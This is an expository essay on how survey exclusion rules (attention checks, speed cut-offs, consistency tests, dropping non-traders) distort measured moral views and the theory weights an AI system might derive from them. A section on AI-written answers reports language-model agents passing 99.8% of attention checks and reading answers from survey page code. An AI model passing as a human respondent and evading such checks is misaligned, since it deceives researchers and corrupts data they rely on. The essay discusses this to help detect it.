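The damage from within-group selection follows a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds. The odds of a view are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who do not. In group B they start at 140 to 60, or 2.33. The pass rate, the share who survive the filter, is 0.6 for members who call the act wrong (84 of 140) and 0.933 for the others (56 of 60). The filter multiplies the top of the fraction by 0.6 and the bottom by 0.933, so

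odds after = odds before × (pass rate of people who hold the view ÷ pass rate of people who do not)

Here the ratio is 0.6/0.933, or about 0.64, and the odds fall to 1.5, a share of 60%. The same ratio would reduce a view held by half of a group to 39%, and one held by a tenth of it to 6.7%. The rarer view loses fewer percentage points, which makes the loss harder to notice, but it loses a larger fraction of its support.

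If several filters run in a row, their ratios multiply. The table shows the effect of three filters like the one above, each with the same pass rates among the people who reach it.

| Filters applied | B's share after reweighting | Members of B left | Share of them who say "wrong" | Reweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200 | 70% | 30% |
| One | 20% | 140 | 60% | 28% |
| Two | 20% | 103 | 49% | 25.8% |
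| Three | 20% | 79 | 38% | 23.7% |

No single step looks drastic, but together they have turned a majority of more than two to one in group B into a minority.

Researchers often use several exclusion rules together. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* combined its attention check with rules that excluded people who did not finish or took less than five minutes. In one experiment, *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* dropped 107 people who made too many mistakes in recalling their own recent decisions. It then excluded 39% of the remaining 1,258 from its main model because a simpler pattern described their choices best. The second exclusion was not a test of quality, and those people stayed in other analyses, but conclusions from the main model apply only to people who remained after both exclusions.

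Three real filters will usually do less damage than the table suggests, because some people fail more than one. Of the respondents who failed the commercial screening that Mercer studied, 35% failed more than one of its checks. Three filters that all flagged the same 60 members of group B would have the same effect as one. A later filter can also have a ratio above 1 and undo some of the harm. To apply the rule to a whole sequence, designers therefore need the pass rate for each view at each step, among the people still in the data.

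### From shares of people to weights on moral theories

When a developer uses shares of respondents as weights on moral theories, the error in the shares becomes an error in the weights. *Accounting for Context* treats the credence in a theory as a stand-in for the proportion of people who favour it. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) goes further and redefines the credence as that proportion.

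In the invented survey, a developer might count everyone who calls the act wrong as a supporter of a theory that forbids it, and everyone else as a supporter of a theory that permits it. The forbidding theory should get a weight of 0.30, but it gets 0.28 after one filter and 0.237 after three. Suppose the act scores −10 under the forbidding theory and +4 under the permitting one, and doing nothing scores 0. By the weighted mean described earlier, the act scores −0.2 with the true weights and +0.08 after one filter, so a system that picks the higher-scoring option would now act instead of doing nothing.

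These ratings make the decision unusually close. The system changes its choice when the forbidding theory's weight falls below 4/14, or about 28.6%. If the permitting theory rated the act only +2, the threshold would be 16.7%, and even three filters would not change the decision.

Martinho and colleagues published enough figures to calculate a similar threshold from real answers. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to make 16 choices each about transport policies that affected car tax, travel time, injuries and deaths. A statistical model sorted the commuters into three classes by their choices. The researchers treated each class's priorities as a moral theory, but didn't match them to theories such as utilitarianism. The largest class, 65% of the sample, wanted improvements in all four areas and cared most about injuries. Another 22% mainly wanted shorter journeys, and 14% cared only about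 lower taxes.

One of the policies reduces injuries and deaths but makes driving slower and more expensive, and another does the reverse. The safer policy scores 1.9 and the other 0.5 because the largest class strongly prefers safety, even though both smaller classes prefer the alternative. If the smaller classes keep their relative sizes, the order reverses once the largest class falls below about 46% of the sample. Two filters, each with the ratio of 0.64 from the invented survey, would reduce the largest class from 65% to about 43%, and a system using the resulting weights would choose the policy with more deaths.

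Many decisions would be less sensitive. When Martinho and colleagues replaced the three classes with a single set of priorities fitted to everyone, the preferred policy changed in only 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs.

### What happens without a filter

Leaving the data alone also has a cost. If a fraction *r* of respondents answer at random and the rest answer sincerely,

measured share = (1 − *r*) × true share + *r* × (share that random answers produce)

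On a yes/no question, random answers split about 50/50. If 20% of people answer at random, a view that 70% hold will appear to have 66% support (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%), and a view that 2% hold will appear to have 11.6%. Of every 116 people who appear to hold the rare view, 100 answered at random.

Noise can distort the results even more if most of the options count as support for a view. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) criticised surveys that offered five answers and counted four of them as support for political violence, so that someone who picks at random appears to support it 80% of the time. In one of their studies, 31% of respondents could not name the state where an event they had just read about happened. If that many people answered at random, a survey would find 24.8% support for violence even if nobody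 supported it. When they used clearer questions and accounted for disengaged respondents, their median estimate was 2.4%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner warn that even a very low rate of error can lead to wrong conclusions about rare behaviour.

Noise left in the data can also misrepresent a whole group's moral views. In an online poll in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and 48% opposed legal abortion. When Pew Research Center repeated the questions a month later with people recruited at random by mail, 3% agreed that the Holocaust is a myth and 23% opposed legal abortion. Pew attributes such gaps largely to people who answer insincerely to collect rewards and often claim to be young.

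How common a view is partly determines whether noise or a skewed filter distorts it more. With 20% random answers and no filter, group B's 70% would read as 66%, which is closer to the truth than the 60% left by the filter that removed more of one view. For a view that 2% of a group hold, the same filter would give 1.3%, while the noise would give 11.6%. Designers may do better to tolerate some noise when they want to know what most members of a minority think, but they usually can't tolerate it when measuring a rare opinion.

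### When a filter does no harm

Weighting can correct for a filter that removes sincere answers if, within every group used for weighting, people with different views pass at the same rate. The ratio in the odds rule is then 1. Pass rates can differ between groups by any amount, provided that some members of each group remain. Designers can divide the sample more finely to make pass rates equal within groups, but this makes it harder to keep someone in every group. In an example in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021), researchers divided people by eight traits at once, and the combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

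Removing only random clicks is safe under a similar condition. People who click at random have moral views too, even if their answers do not express them. Grimmer (2023), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, notes that dropping them can bias conclusions about the general population, and *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* found that they are more often young and less educated. Weighting by age and education corrects for this only if inattentive people would, on reflection, agree with attentive people of the same age and education as often as those attentive people agree with each other. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in a later paper with the same title as Grimmer's, add that checks wrongly flag some people who were answering sincerely.

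A filter can also be harmless because it removes very few people. If it removes a fraction *f* of a group, no percentage for that group can move by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). Removing 5% of group B could change its figures by at most 5.3 points, and the reweighted total by about 1 point. Designers need to check the fraction removed from each group separately, because a filter that removes only 10 of 1,000 people removes half of a 20-person group if all 10 belong to it.

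All of this has to hold for each question, since a filter can be unrelated to people's views on one subject and closely related to their views on another. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimated the correlation between people's reluctance to respond and their answers to questions in a US election survey. The correlation ranged from almost zero to about 0.5, depending on the question. Correcting for it substantially changed the results for a few attitude questions and barely changed them for most of the others.

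## Attention and comprehension checks

Researchers routinely remove people who fail attention checks, which seem less likely than other filters to depend on moral views. But some careful readers also fail, and some groups fail more often than others.

### How attentive people fail a check

An instructed-response item tells people which answer to give. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* used one that ended "If you are paying attention, please choose Silver below", and only 1.4% of 62,639 people chose anything else. Few attentive readers will get such an item wrong by mistake, but some refuse to follow the instruction. Rettig and Blom point out in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* that surveys often promise there are no right or wrong answers, and an item with one right answer contradicts this. They cite Silber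 and colleagues, who found that a small share of respondents deliberately ignored the instruction and that more complied when the survey better explained why researchers use such checks.

Careless people can also pass by luck or habit. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, told 1,112 Turkish students to choose "Neutral", and 11.3% failed. "Neutral" was the middle option, so a student who ticked the middle option for every question would have passed.

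A bogus item is a statement that everyone should reject or everyone should accept. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they were born on February 30th, whether they had travelled to the Moon three times and whether they could read and write. They excluded anyone who gave even one wrong answer. Rettig and Blom warn that attentive people sometimes overthink such items or take an impossible statement as an exaggeration. For example, the parent of a newborn might agree with "I never sleep", meaning that they are exhausted.

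In an instructional manipulation check, survey researchers hide an instruction in the text before a question, telling respondents to do something unusual, such as type "I read the instructions" into the answer box. Hardly anyone passes by luck, but the instruction is easier to miss in a long text, particularly for someone reading in a second language, and many people skip instructions if the question seems clear without them.

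A speed cut-off excludes anyone who finishes a page or a survey faster than the designers think a careful reader could. It needs no extra question, but it excludes fast readers along with people who did not read.

A comprehension question asks about the content, such as who would die if the trolley changed tracks. This is close to what researchers need to know in a moral survey, because someone who has misunderstood a case is judging a different one. It is also the most demanding kind of check, because people have to remember the text and sometimes draw an inference from it. Rettig and Blom note that success tends to rise with education. If the comprehension question is harder than the dilemma, it will remove people who understood the dilemma well enough to judge it.

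### A hidden instruction in a German survey

Most research on attention checks uses volunteers from commercial survey sites. Rettig and Blom instead tested 4,026 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits from the general population by random sampling. In November 2018, members saw a question about how they would vote in a referendum on Germany leaving the European Union. The text above the question told them not to answer it and to click the panel's logo at the top of the page. The logo normally did nothing, so anyone who clicked it had almost certainly read the instruction.

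Rettig and Blom randomly gave people one of four versions of the text, from 58 to 347 words long. With the shortest, 79.4% passed. The pass rate fell to 64.9% with one paragraph of background, 57.5% with two and 41.1% with four. Across all versions it was 60.8%, so excluding everyone who failed this one question would have removed about two-fifths of a high-quality sample.

After adjustment for age, sex, occupation and text length, the odds of passing were about twice as high for university graduates as for people with at most a basic school-leaving certificate, the lowest education group. Calculated from Rettig and Blom's figures, the pass rates were about 65% for graduates and 52% for the lowest group. Removing those who failed would have cut the lowest group from 15.5% of the sample to 13.2% and raised graduates from 33.2% to 35.8%. Women and older people also passed more often, as did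 new panel members compared with people who had been answering the panel's surveys for four to six years. Longer texts lowered everyone's pass rate, but Rettig and Blom found no evidence that they widened the gaps between groups.

Weighting by education may not repair this skew, because people with the same education may fail at different rates depending on their views. Some people already have firm opinions about the European Union and see no need to read the background. Rettig and Blom accept that such people may give good answers, and say that existing checks cannot distinguish them from careless respondents. Moral surveys probably have the same problem. A Catholic who has thought about abortion for years might skip four paragraphs of introduction and still give a considered answer, while someone with no settled view reads every word. The check would then disproportionately remove people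 with firm convictions.

Rettig and Blom also compared the hidden instruction with a speed cut-off of 300 milliseconds per word, which set a minimum of 17 seconds for the shortest text and 104 for the longest. The two methods gave the same result for 82.9% of respondents. Another 10.2% failed the cut-off but had clicked on the logo as instructed. Of these, 43.8% were graduates and only 10.6% came from the lowest education group. Some may have skimmed until they reached the instruction, but they clearly didn't ignore the text. The remaining 6.9% passed the cut-off but missed the instruction, and a quarter of them came from the lowest education group.

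After the speed cut-off, 15.2% of the sample had the lowest level of education and 33.1% were graduates, almost exactly the original mix. Graduates were more likely to read the text, but the cut-off wrongly removed more of the graduates who did, and these two effects offset each other. A designer who looked only at the percentages would prefer the cut-off to the hidden instruction.

### Who fails in other studies

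Other research is less consistent. In the studies that Rettig and Blom review, younger people usually do worse, but two studies found no difference by age. Three found that men do worse than women, and three found no difference. Less educated people fail more often in several studies, though the size of the gap is disputed. Rettig and Blom describe a 2014 paper by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances as finding barely any difference by education, but Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, cite it as evidence that respondents who are less educated, young, Black or male are more likely to fail.

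*Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* (Braitman, Strowger and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 407 students at a US university that included eight checks. Among Black students, 21.2% failed at least one check, compared with 10.5% of other students. Failure was unrelated to age, gender or year of study. Black students were more likely to have come from a pool of psychology students who took part for course credit. Students in that pool failed more often overall, but the racial gap also appeared within it.

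Braitman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that removing people who fail a check may not limit a sample's diversity. By their figures, removing everyone who failed would have lowered the Black share of the sample only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.3%. But their conclusion is about the mix of groups, and they did not test whether the 24 Black students who failed differed in outlook from the 89 who passed.

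*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) came closer to testing this. In five studies, American adults read a short passage about a policy or a piece of news and answered factual questions about it. Only age and race, and not party, ideology or interest in politics, were consistently related to passing, and those relationships were modest. This is the best evidence here that passing a comprehension check can be unrelated to people's opinions. However, the passages were deliberately bland, and the studies compared political positions, not moral or religious ones.

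Blatte and Schaffner cite a result that points the other way. In a survey about climate change, nearly 58% of respondents failed to follow a hidden instruction, and they differed from the main sample on five measures of attitude, in education and in the size of their town. The result is hard to interpret. If the people who failed were careless, their recorded attitudes are partly noise, which would differ from the attentive people's answers even if both groups held the same views.

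The language of a survey may also affect who passes these checks. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* (Olamijuwon, 2021) reports a survey of young adults in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The survey was in English, which many people there speak as a second language. Only 59% of respondents passed all the checks, and 30% passed none. There was no version in another language for comparison, so the results cannot separate difficulty with English from lack of effort.

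In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) argue that attention checks can remove people who are less conscientious or have symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Surveys seldom measure either trait, so these exclusions usually don't show up in demographic tables, and designers usually cannot correct for them by weighting.

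### Trolley dilemmas in 45 countries

The largest example from moral psychology is the study by Bago and colleagues. They repeated earlier American experiments that used versions of the trolley problem to test what makes people object to sacrificing one person to save five. Depending on the version, a bystander saves the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path by hand or with a pole, dropping him through a trap door, or diverting the trolley onto a track where the man is working. Each participant rated one of these acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), then judged a similar dilemma about a speedboat.

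In their main analysis, Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who finished the survey. They removed anyone who failed an attention check or a bogus item, was still confused when answering, had technical problems, was not a native speaker of the survey's language, or already knew dilemmas of this kind.

The supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* shows that this check was demanding. People had to pick the description of their dilemma from a list of six. Two of the descriptions differed only in whether Joe pushed the man with his bare hands or with a pole. Two others had Joe divert the trolley onto a side track, and differed in whether the five would have survived if nobody had been standing on that track.

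Bago and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters, following an earlier study of moral preferences. The Eastern cluster included China, India, Japan and Pakistan. The Southern cluster included France, Turkey, Hungary and several Latin American countries. The Western cluster included the United States, Germany and Australia.

The paper reports attention check failures in each of its two studies as a percentage of everyone in the cluster, including people who took part only in the other study, so the figures are easy to misread. The large gap in study 1, 18.6% in the Eastern cluster against 7.2% in the Western one, is misleading because most Western participants were in study 2 and could not have failed the check in study 1. Each person judged only one trolley dilemma, so nobody was in both studies, and adding a cluster's two figures gives its overall failure rate.

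| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished the survey | 3,877 | 5,333 | 18,292 |
| Failed the trolley attention check | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Still confused when they answered | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Already knew such dilemmas | 43% | 47% | 56% |
| Share of the sample before exclusions | 14.1% | 19.4% | 66.5% |
| Share of the trolley sample after exclusions | 12.7% | 23.6% | 63.7% |

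The gap between East and West is still 13 points. Lack of schooling probably doesn't explain it, because 75% of the Eastern participants had higher education, compared with 38% of the Western ones. Translation may have contributed to the gap. Bago and colleagues suggest that people outside the West may have struggled with some of the speedboat dilemmas, which other researchers had written for Americans.

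On its own, the attention check would have reduced the Eastern share of the sample from 14.1% to 11.8% and raised the Western share to 69.2%. The final mix was closer to the original because the familiarity rule removed more Westerners. A designer who compared only the original and final samples would see little sign that the attention check had removed respondents from the Eastern cluster at the highest rate.

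The exclusions affected some of what the study could conclude about each culture. In every cluster, whatever the exclusions, people objected more to a killing when Joe used his own strength. Bago and colleagues also tested whether using force made a bigger difference when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, and treated anything above 10 as strong evidence. For the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factor was well above 10 in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern one. The researchers had wanted 1,800 people per cluster for this test, but the exclusions left 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern one. With no exclusions, the evidence was strong in the Eastern cluster as well.

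They had also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on their duties to the group. All the tests of this prediction were inconclusive after the exclusions. When everyone was included, a country's collectivism was associated with the predicted pattern in the speedboat dilemmas (Bayes factor 5.1). In the trolley dilemmas, the pattern was associated with individuals' collectivism on one of two scales (Bayes factor 9.8).

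This does not prove that the checks had hidden a real cultural difference. Bago and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and each association appeared in only one of the two kinds of dilemma. They call the evidence strong in their discussion of limitations, but both figures fall short of their own threshold for strong evidence, and elsewhere they call it moderate. The full sample was also about five times as large, which makes any real association easier to detect. Careless answers do not obviously explain the associations, though. Random ratings would blur the differences between dilemmas, so more careless answers in collectivist countries should have weakened the predicted pattern there. Bago and colleagues warn that strict exclusions "may be entirely unnecessary and even hurt the discovery of new effects".

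Other results from the same study support using the checks. With all exclusions applied, Western participants rated dropping a man through a trap door 1.46 points less acceptable than diverting the trolley towards him. When Bago and colleagues kept people who were already familiar with such dilemmas but applied the other exclusions, the difference was 1.33 points. With no exclusions, it fell to 0.72, and it also shrank by a third or more in the other clusters. Many people who failed the checks had probably not understood which dilemma they were judging.

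Some participants who failed the check may have forgotten the detail because it didn't matter to their moral judgment. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong would reject the act whether Joe used a pole or a trap door. That person could read the dilemma carefully and still forget which he used, while someone who weighs each feature of the case would remember. Within a group, the check would then remove people who hold an absolute prohibition on killing more often than others. Bago and colleagues did not test this. A designer could reduce the risk by asking only about facts that matter on any moral view, such as how many people die.

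### How careless answers distort small groups

Blatte and Schaffner looked for careless answers in the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans by the polling firm YouGov. YouGov had already dropped people who rushed, skipped too many questions, gave the same answer too often or wrote nonsense. About a tenth of the remaining respondents still supported two opposite policies on abortion or policing, such as always allowing abortion and always making it illegal.

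In the 2022 survey, 839 of 60,000 people identified as transgender, and 240 of these had contradicted themselves at least once, three times the rate in the whole sample. Blatte and Schaffner attribute the higher rate to some of them not being transgender. Random clicks can make a small group look larger than it is, just as they inflate apparent support for a rare opinion.

Among self-described transgender voters, 18% of those who never contradicted themselves said they had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, compared with 34% of those with one contradiction and 45% of those with two. Removing everyone with a contradiction widened Joe Biden's lead in the group from 59 points to 69. Among Hispanic respondents, a much larger group, the same removal changed Trump's share by only 1.8 points.

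The same thing could happen to a small religious group in a moral survey. If a designer keeps every respondent to protect the group's views, the group's results may partly describe careless people from the majority. These errors may not average out. In the Turkish study, Ertuna and colleagues found signs that careless students tended to agree with statements regardless of content. If a survey's items begin "It is wrong to...", such people will make the group look stricter than it is.

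Weighting can make this worse by counting careless answers more heavily. In the 2020 election survey, people who contradicted themselves on both topics received an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for people who never did. Those who contradicted themselves got more weight because they tended to belong to groups that the survey had trouble recruiting.

Random clicking also makes differences in pass rates harder to interpret. If careless respondents select a minority group by accident, that group will look less attentive than it is. This error should be largest for very small groups, so it is less likely to explain the result for Black students, who made up more than a quarter of Braitman and colleagues' sample.

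Attention checks catch only some of the people who spoil the data. Pew Research Center classed respondents as bogus if they reported living abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, took the survey more than once or approved of everything they were asked about. Of these respondents, 84% passed the attention check and 87% were not unusually fast. On a crowdsourcing site, bogus respondents took about 12 minutes, compared with 8 for the others. Many seemed to be trying hard to give acceptable answers. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced many apparent bots to people abroad with poor English who fill in surveys for money. An attention check will not stop someone who reads carefully in order to be paid, but it may well exclude a sincere immigrant with the same level of English.

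### Answers written by AI

AI can now pass these checks more reliably than people can. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used a language model to complete surveys on its own. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of checks that included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) adds that such programs can sometimes find the right answer in the code of the survey's web page.

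It is less clear how often this happens in real surveys. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of regular users with 712,930 submissions they had made on a survey platform. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and the rate had not detectably risen in more than three years. Those who used it were almost always paid, even when the instructions had banned it. The participants had donated their histories, which heavy cheats may be less willing to do, and the method could not detect help from other chatbots. Still, it is better evidence than surveys that ask people whether they cheat.

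Even a small number of AI submissions weakens the case for attention checks, because the checks remove people and leave the AI submissions in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions come from AI and all 100 pass. If people pass at the German rate of 60.8%, 547 of the other 900 remain, and AI's share rises from 10% to 15.5%. If AI's share starts at 1%, it rises to 1.6%. Harder checks would remove more people, probably the less educated first, and would do little to stop a program like Westwood's. The results would be especially misleading in a benchmark for AI systems, since a model's answers could seem to match the public's when they partly matched those of other models.

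Designers may do better to look at how someone fills in the survey. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against programs that imitate a whole respondent, but that these programs still left distinctive traces in their behaviour. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the survey platform Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and most of the AI surveys came from ordinary chatbots, not from programs built to avoid detection. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes and asking people directly whether they used AI. Some programs in that study identified themselves as AI and refused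 to answer surveys meant for humans.

Behavioural checks could also skew the sample. Someone who copies each question into a translation tool and pastes back an answer may look much like someone who lets a chatbot do the survey. Before removing people on this basis, designers would need to know how often the check flags respondents reading in a second language.

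## Consistency tests

Designers may test respondents for any of three kinds of consistency. The first is giving the same answer when a question is repeated. The second is giving answers that don't contradict each other, as they would if someone supported both banning an act and always allowing it. The third is being willing to trade one value against another, giving up some of one good thing for enough of something else.

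Checking whether respondents repeat their answers is the only one of these tests that comes close to measuring only noise, because any answer passes if the respondent gives it again. Checking whether answers to different questions are consistent often requires a theory of which answers imply which others. Being willing to trade one value off against another is itself a moral position, and someone who answers at random will usually appear to hold it.

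### The same question on another day

Sincere people also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, and people could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came back in every session, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, who had each answered at least half of the 600 questions. They discarded sessions where a participant failed an attention check.

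When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals stuck to their own choice at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their usual choice in 10 to 14% of their answers on average, depending on the pair. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%.) Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study made the same choice every time on every pair.

Slips probably explain little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the divisive pairs, answers that broke with a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for answers that matched it. People wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by the priorities that Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices. This suggests hesitation over close calls more than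 carelessness.

A filter that ignores question difficulty can therefore remove many sincere people. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will answer a repeated question differently 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If a designer repeats three such questions and excludes anyone who changes an answer, the rule removes 56% of these people and 87.5% of those who click at random. If people make their usual choice 99.4% of the time, as they did on some of the easier pairs, the same rule removes only 3.5% of them and just as many random clickers as before.

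Repeated questions should be easy, but a question that is easy for most people may be hard for some. Assisted suicide might be an easy question for a committed secularist and for a strict Catholic, but a hard one for a Catholic who has nursed a dying parent. A repetition test on this question would keep people with firm views on both sides and remove many who feel torn.

People may also change their minds between sessions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

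The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see whether their priorities had shifted. By the study's two measures, 147 people were relatively steady in both their answers and their priorities, and 153 were relatively unsteady in both. Many of the steadier people relied on fewer facts about the patients as time went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or were working out what mattered to them. The unsteady people kept changing how much weight they gave each fact, and may have been still forming a view or answering haphazardly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone changed, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

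Conversation can change people's answers too. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the discussion, and six were unsure of some judgments. A test that compared answers from before and after the interview would have penalised people for reconsidering their views.

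Developers have an incentive to drop unsteady people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, one type of AI model trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. Excluding the unsteady group would make the system look more accurate, whether its members had been careless or reconsidering.

Some of the wavering may come from forms that do not let people express indecision. In a pilot study for *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people could choose to flip a coin between two kidney patients, and did so in 30% of their answers. Another 60 people had to pick a patient. If the undecided people in this group had picked at random, the less popular patient would have received about 23% of the choices. That patient received 17%, so forced answers cannot simply be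 treated as coin flips. Someone who would consistently choose the coin may still look erratic on a form that does not offer it.

### Refusing to give up years of life

Health economists have long experience with respondents who will not trade. To measure how bad an illness is, they often use the time trade-off, which asks people how much life they would give up to avoid it. Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, give the example of someone who thinks seven years in good health would be as good as ten years in a wheelchair. The value of life in a wheelchair is then

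value = years in good health ÷ years with the condition = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

On this scale, perfect health is 1 and death is 0. Health systems use these values to compare treatments and decide which to fund. A person who refuses to give up any time gives the condition a value of 1, and researchers call this person a non-trader.

Suppose a woman believes that life belongs to God and that nobody may choose to shorten it. She answers a survey about how much of her life she would give up to avoid ten years of blindness, then ten years of chronic pain, then ten years of severe depression. Each time, she refuses to give up a single day. She applies one rule consistently and would give the same answers next week. She also never rates a severe illness above a mild one, because she gives every illness the same value. But in the data she looks like someone who gave the same answer to everything and thinks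 chronic pain is as good as perfect health. A quality check could easily score this as a failure to engage.

The value of 1 does misrepresent her, because she may dread pain as much as anyone. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* (Barry, Hobbins and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about people who will not rate any condition as worse than death. Her answer is poor evidence about how bad pain is, which is what a health economist wants to know, but good evidence about whether she thinks people may shorten their lives to escape it, which is often the question in a moral survey.

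Several studies have found that religious people trade less. Jakubczyk, Golicki and Niewada (2016), in *(Belief in) life after death impacts the utility of life before it*, used a Polish survey in which 321 people each valued 23 health states. About a third of them definitely believed in life after death. Their odds of being non-traders were 1.97 times as high, and they were less likely to rate a state as worse than death. Religious respondents also spent slightly longer on the task and found it slightly harder, though neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no sign that they made less effort.

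In the Irish study by Barry and colleagues, 160 people each valued ten health states. Weekly churchgoers were less likely to support euthanasia, and opponents of euthanasia were less likely to rate a state as worse than death. But more than 40% of weekly churchgoers thought a doctor should be allowed to end the life of a patient with a painful, incurable disease who asked for it, so weighting by church attendance would be a crude way to restore the views of people who oppose ending life. The sample was small and almost entirely Catholic, and the main analysis assumed that churchgoing affects the valuations only through people's views on euthanasia.

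Evidence from the Netherlands is weaker. In *Back to the future*, van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,067 people, 56% of whom believed in some form of life after death. In the final analysis, believers gave up 0.21 fewer years out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 fewer to 0.01 more. This narrowly missed statistical significance and is compatible with either no effect or a small one in the same direction as in Poland. The link had been significant in an earlier model that left out several other attitudes, such as willingness to take health risks. Believing in an afterlife also differs from believing that God forbids people to shorten their lives.

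Stalmeier and Roudijk's review says in its text that religious people traded less in six of seven studies, but its table gives seven of eight. Both counts overstate the agreement because the review included only statistically significant findings, leaving out null results like the Dutch one. Spencer, Tomeny and colleagues (2018), in *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes*, call the evidence on religion ambiguous. Stalmeier and Roudijk suggest that religion strengthens people's psychological defences against thoughts of death, which would make a refusal to trade less like a considered principle. But Stalmeier, Rencz and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious death thoughts*, found that such thoughts were unrelated to the values people gave to a hypothetical life in a wheelchair.

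### What happens when researchers drop the refusals

Some valuation studies explicitly exclude non-traders, the respondents who refuse every trade. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a skin disease, removed 5 of its 120 respondents because they had given every condition the same value, either 1 or some other number. Other studies exclude non-traders indirectly. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’* describes national studies that dropped data in which every health state had the same value. This rule removes non-traders because refusing every trade gives every state the same value.

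Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, say that excluding non-traders is not common practice and consider it inappropriate, because for some people the value of life approaches infinity. They cite a review in which non-traders made up 57% of respondents on average, so excluding them could remove most of a sample. They also say that less educated people are more likely to be non-traders. In most of the studies that Stalmeier and Roudijk reviewed, however, people of higher social status gave up fewer years, so the filter's effect on the mix of education levels may vary from survey to survey.

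The Polish odds ratio of 1.97 gives an idea of the effect on religious groups. If strong believers are a third of a sample and 20% of everyone else refuses to trade, that ratio means 33% of the strong believers refuse. Excluding every refusal would reduce strong believers' share of the sample from 33% to about 30%. Reweighting could restore their share, but not the view that life may never be shortened, because nobody left in the data would hold it.

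*Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* (Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky, 2022) kept the answers of non-traders, people who refused to give up any years of life for better health. The study asked 2,001 Hungarians to value five sets of skin disease symptoms with a slider that ran from 0 to 10 years in half-year steps, and 317 of them set it to zero every time. The slider started at five years, so they had to move it for each condition. Someone choosing positions at random would produce five zeros about once in four million attempts, so these answers were not random clicks, though some people may have dragged the slider to the end out of laziness.

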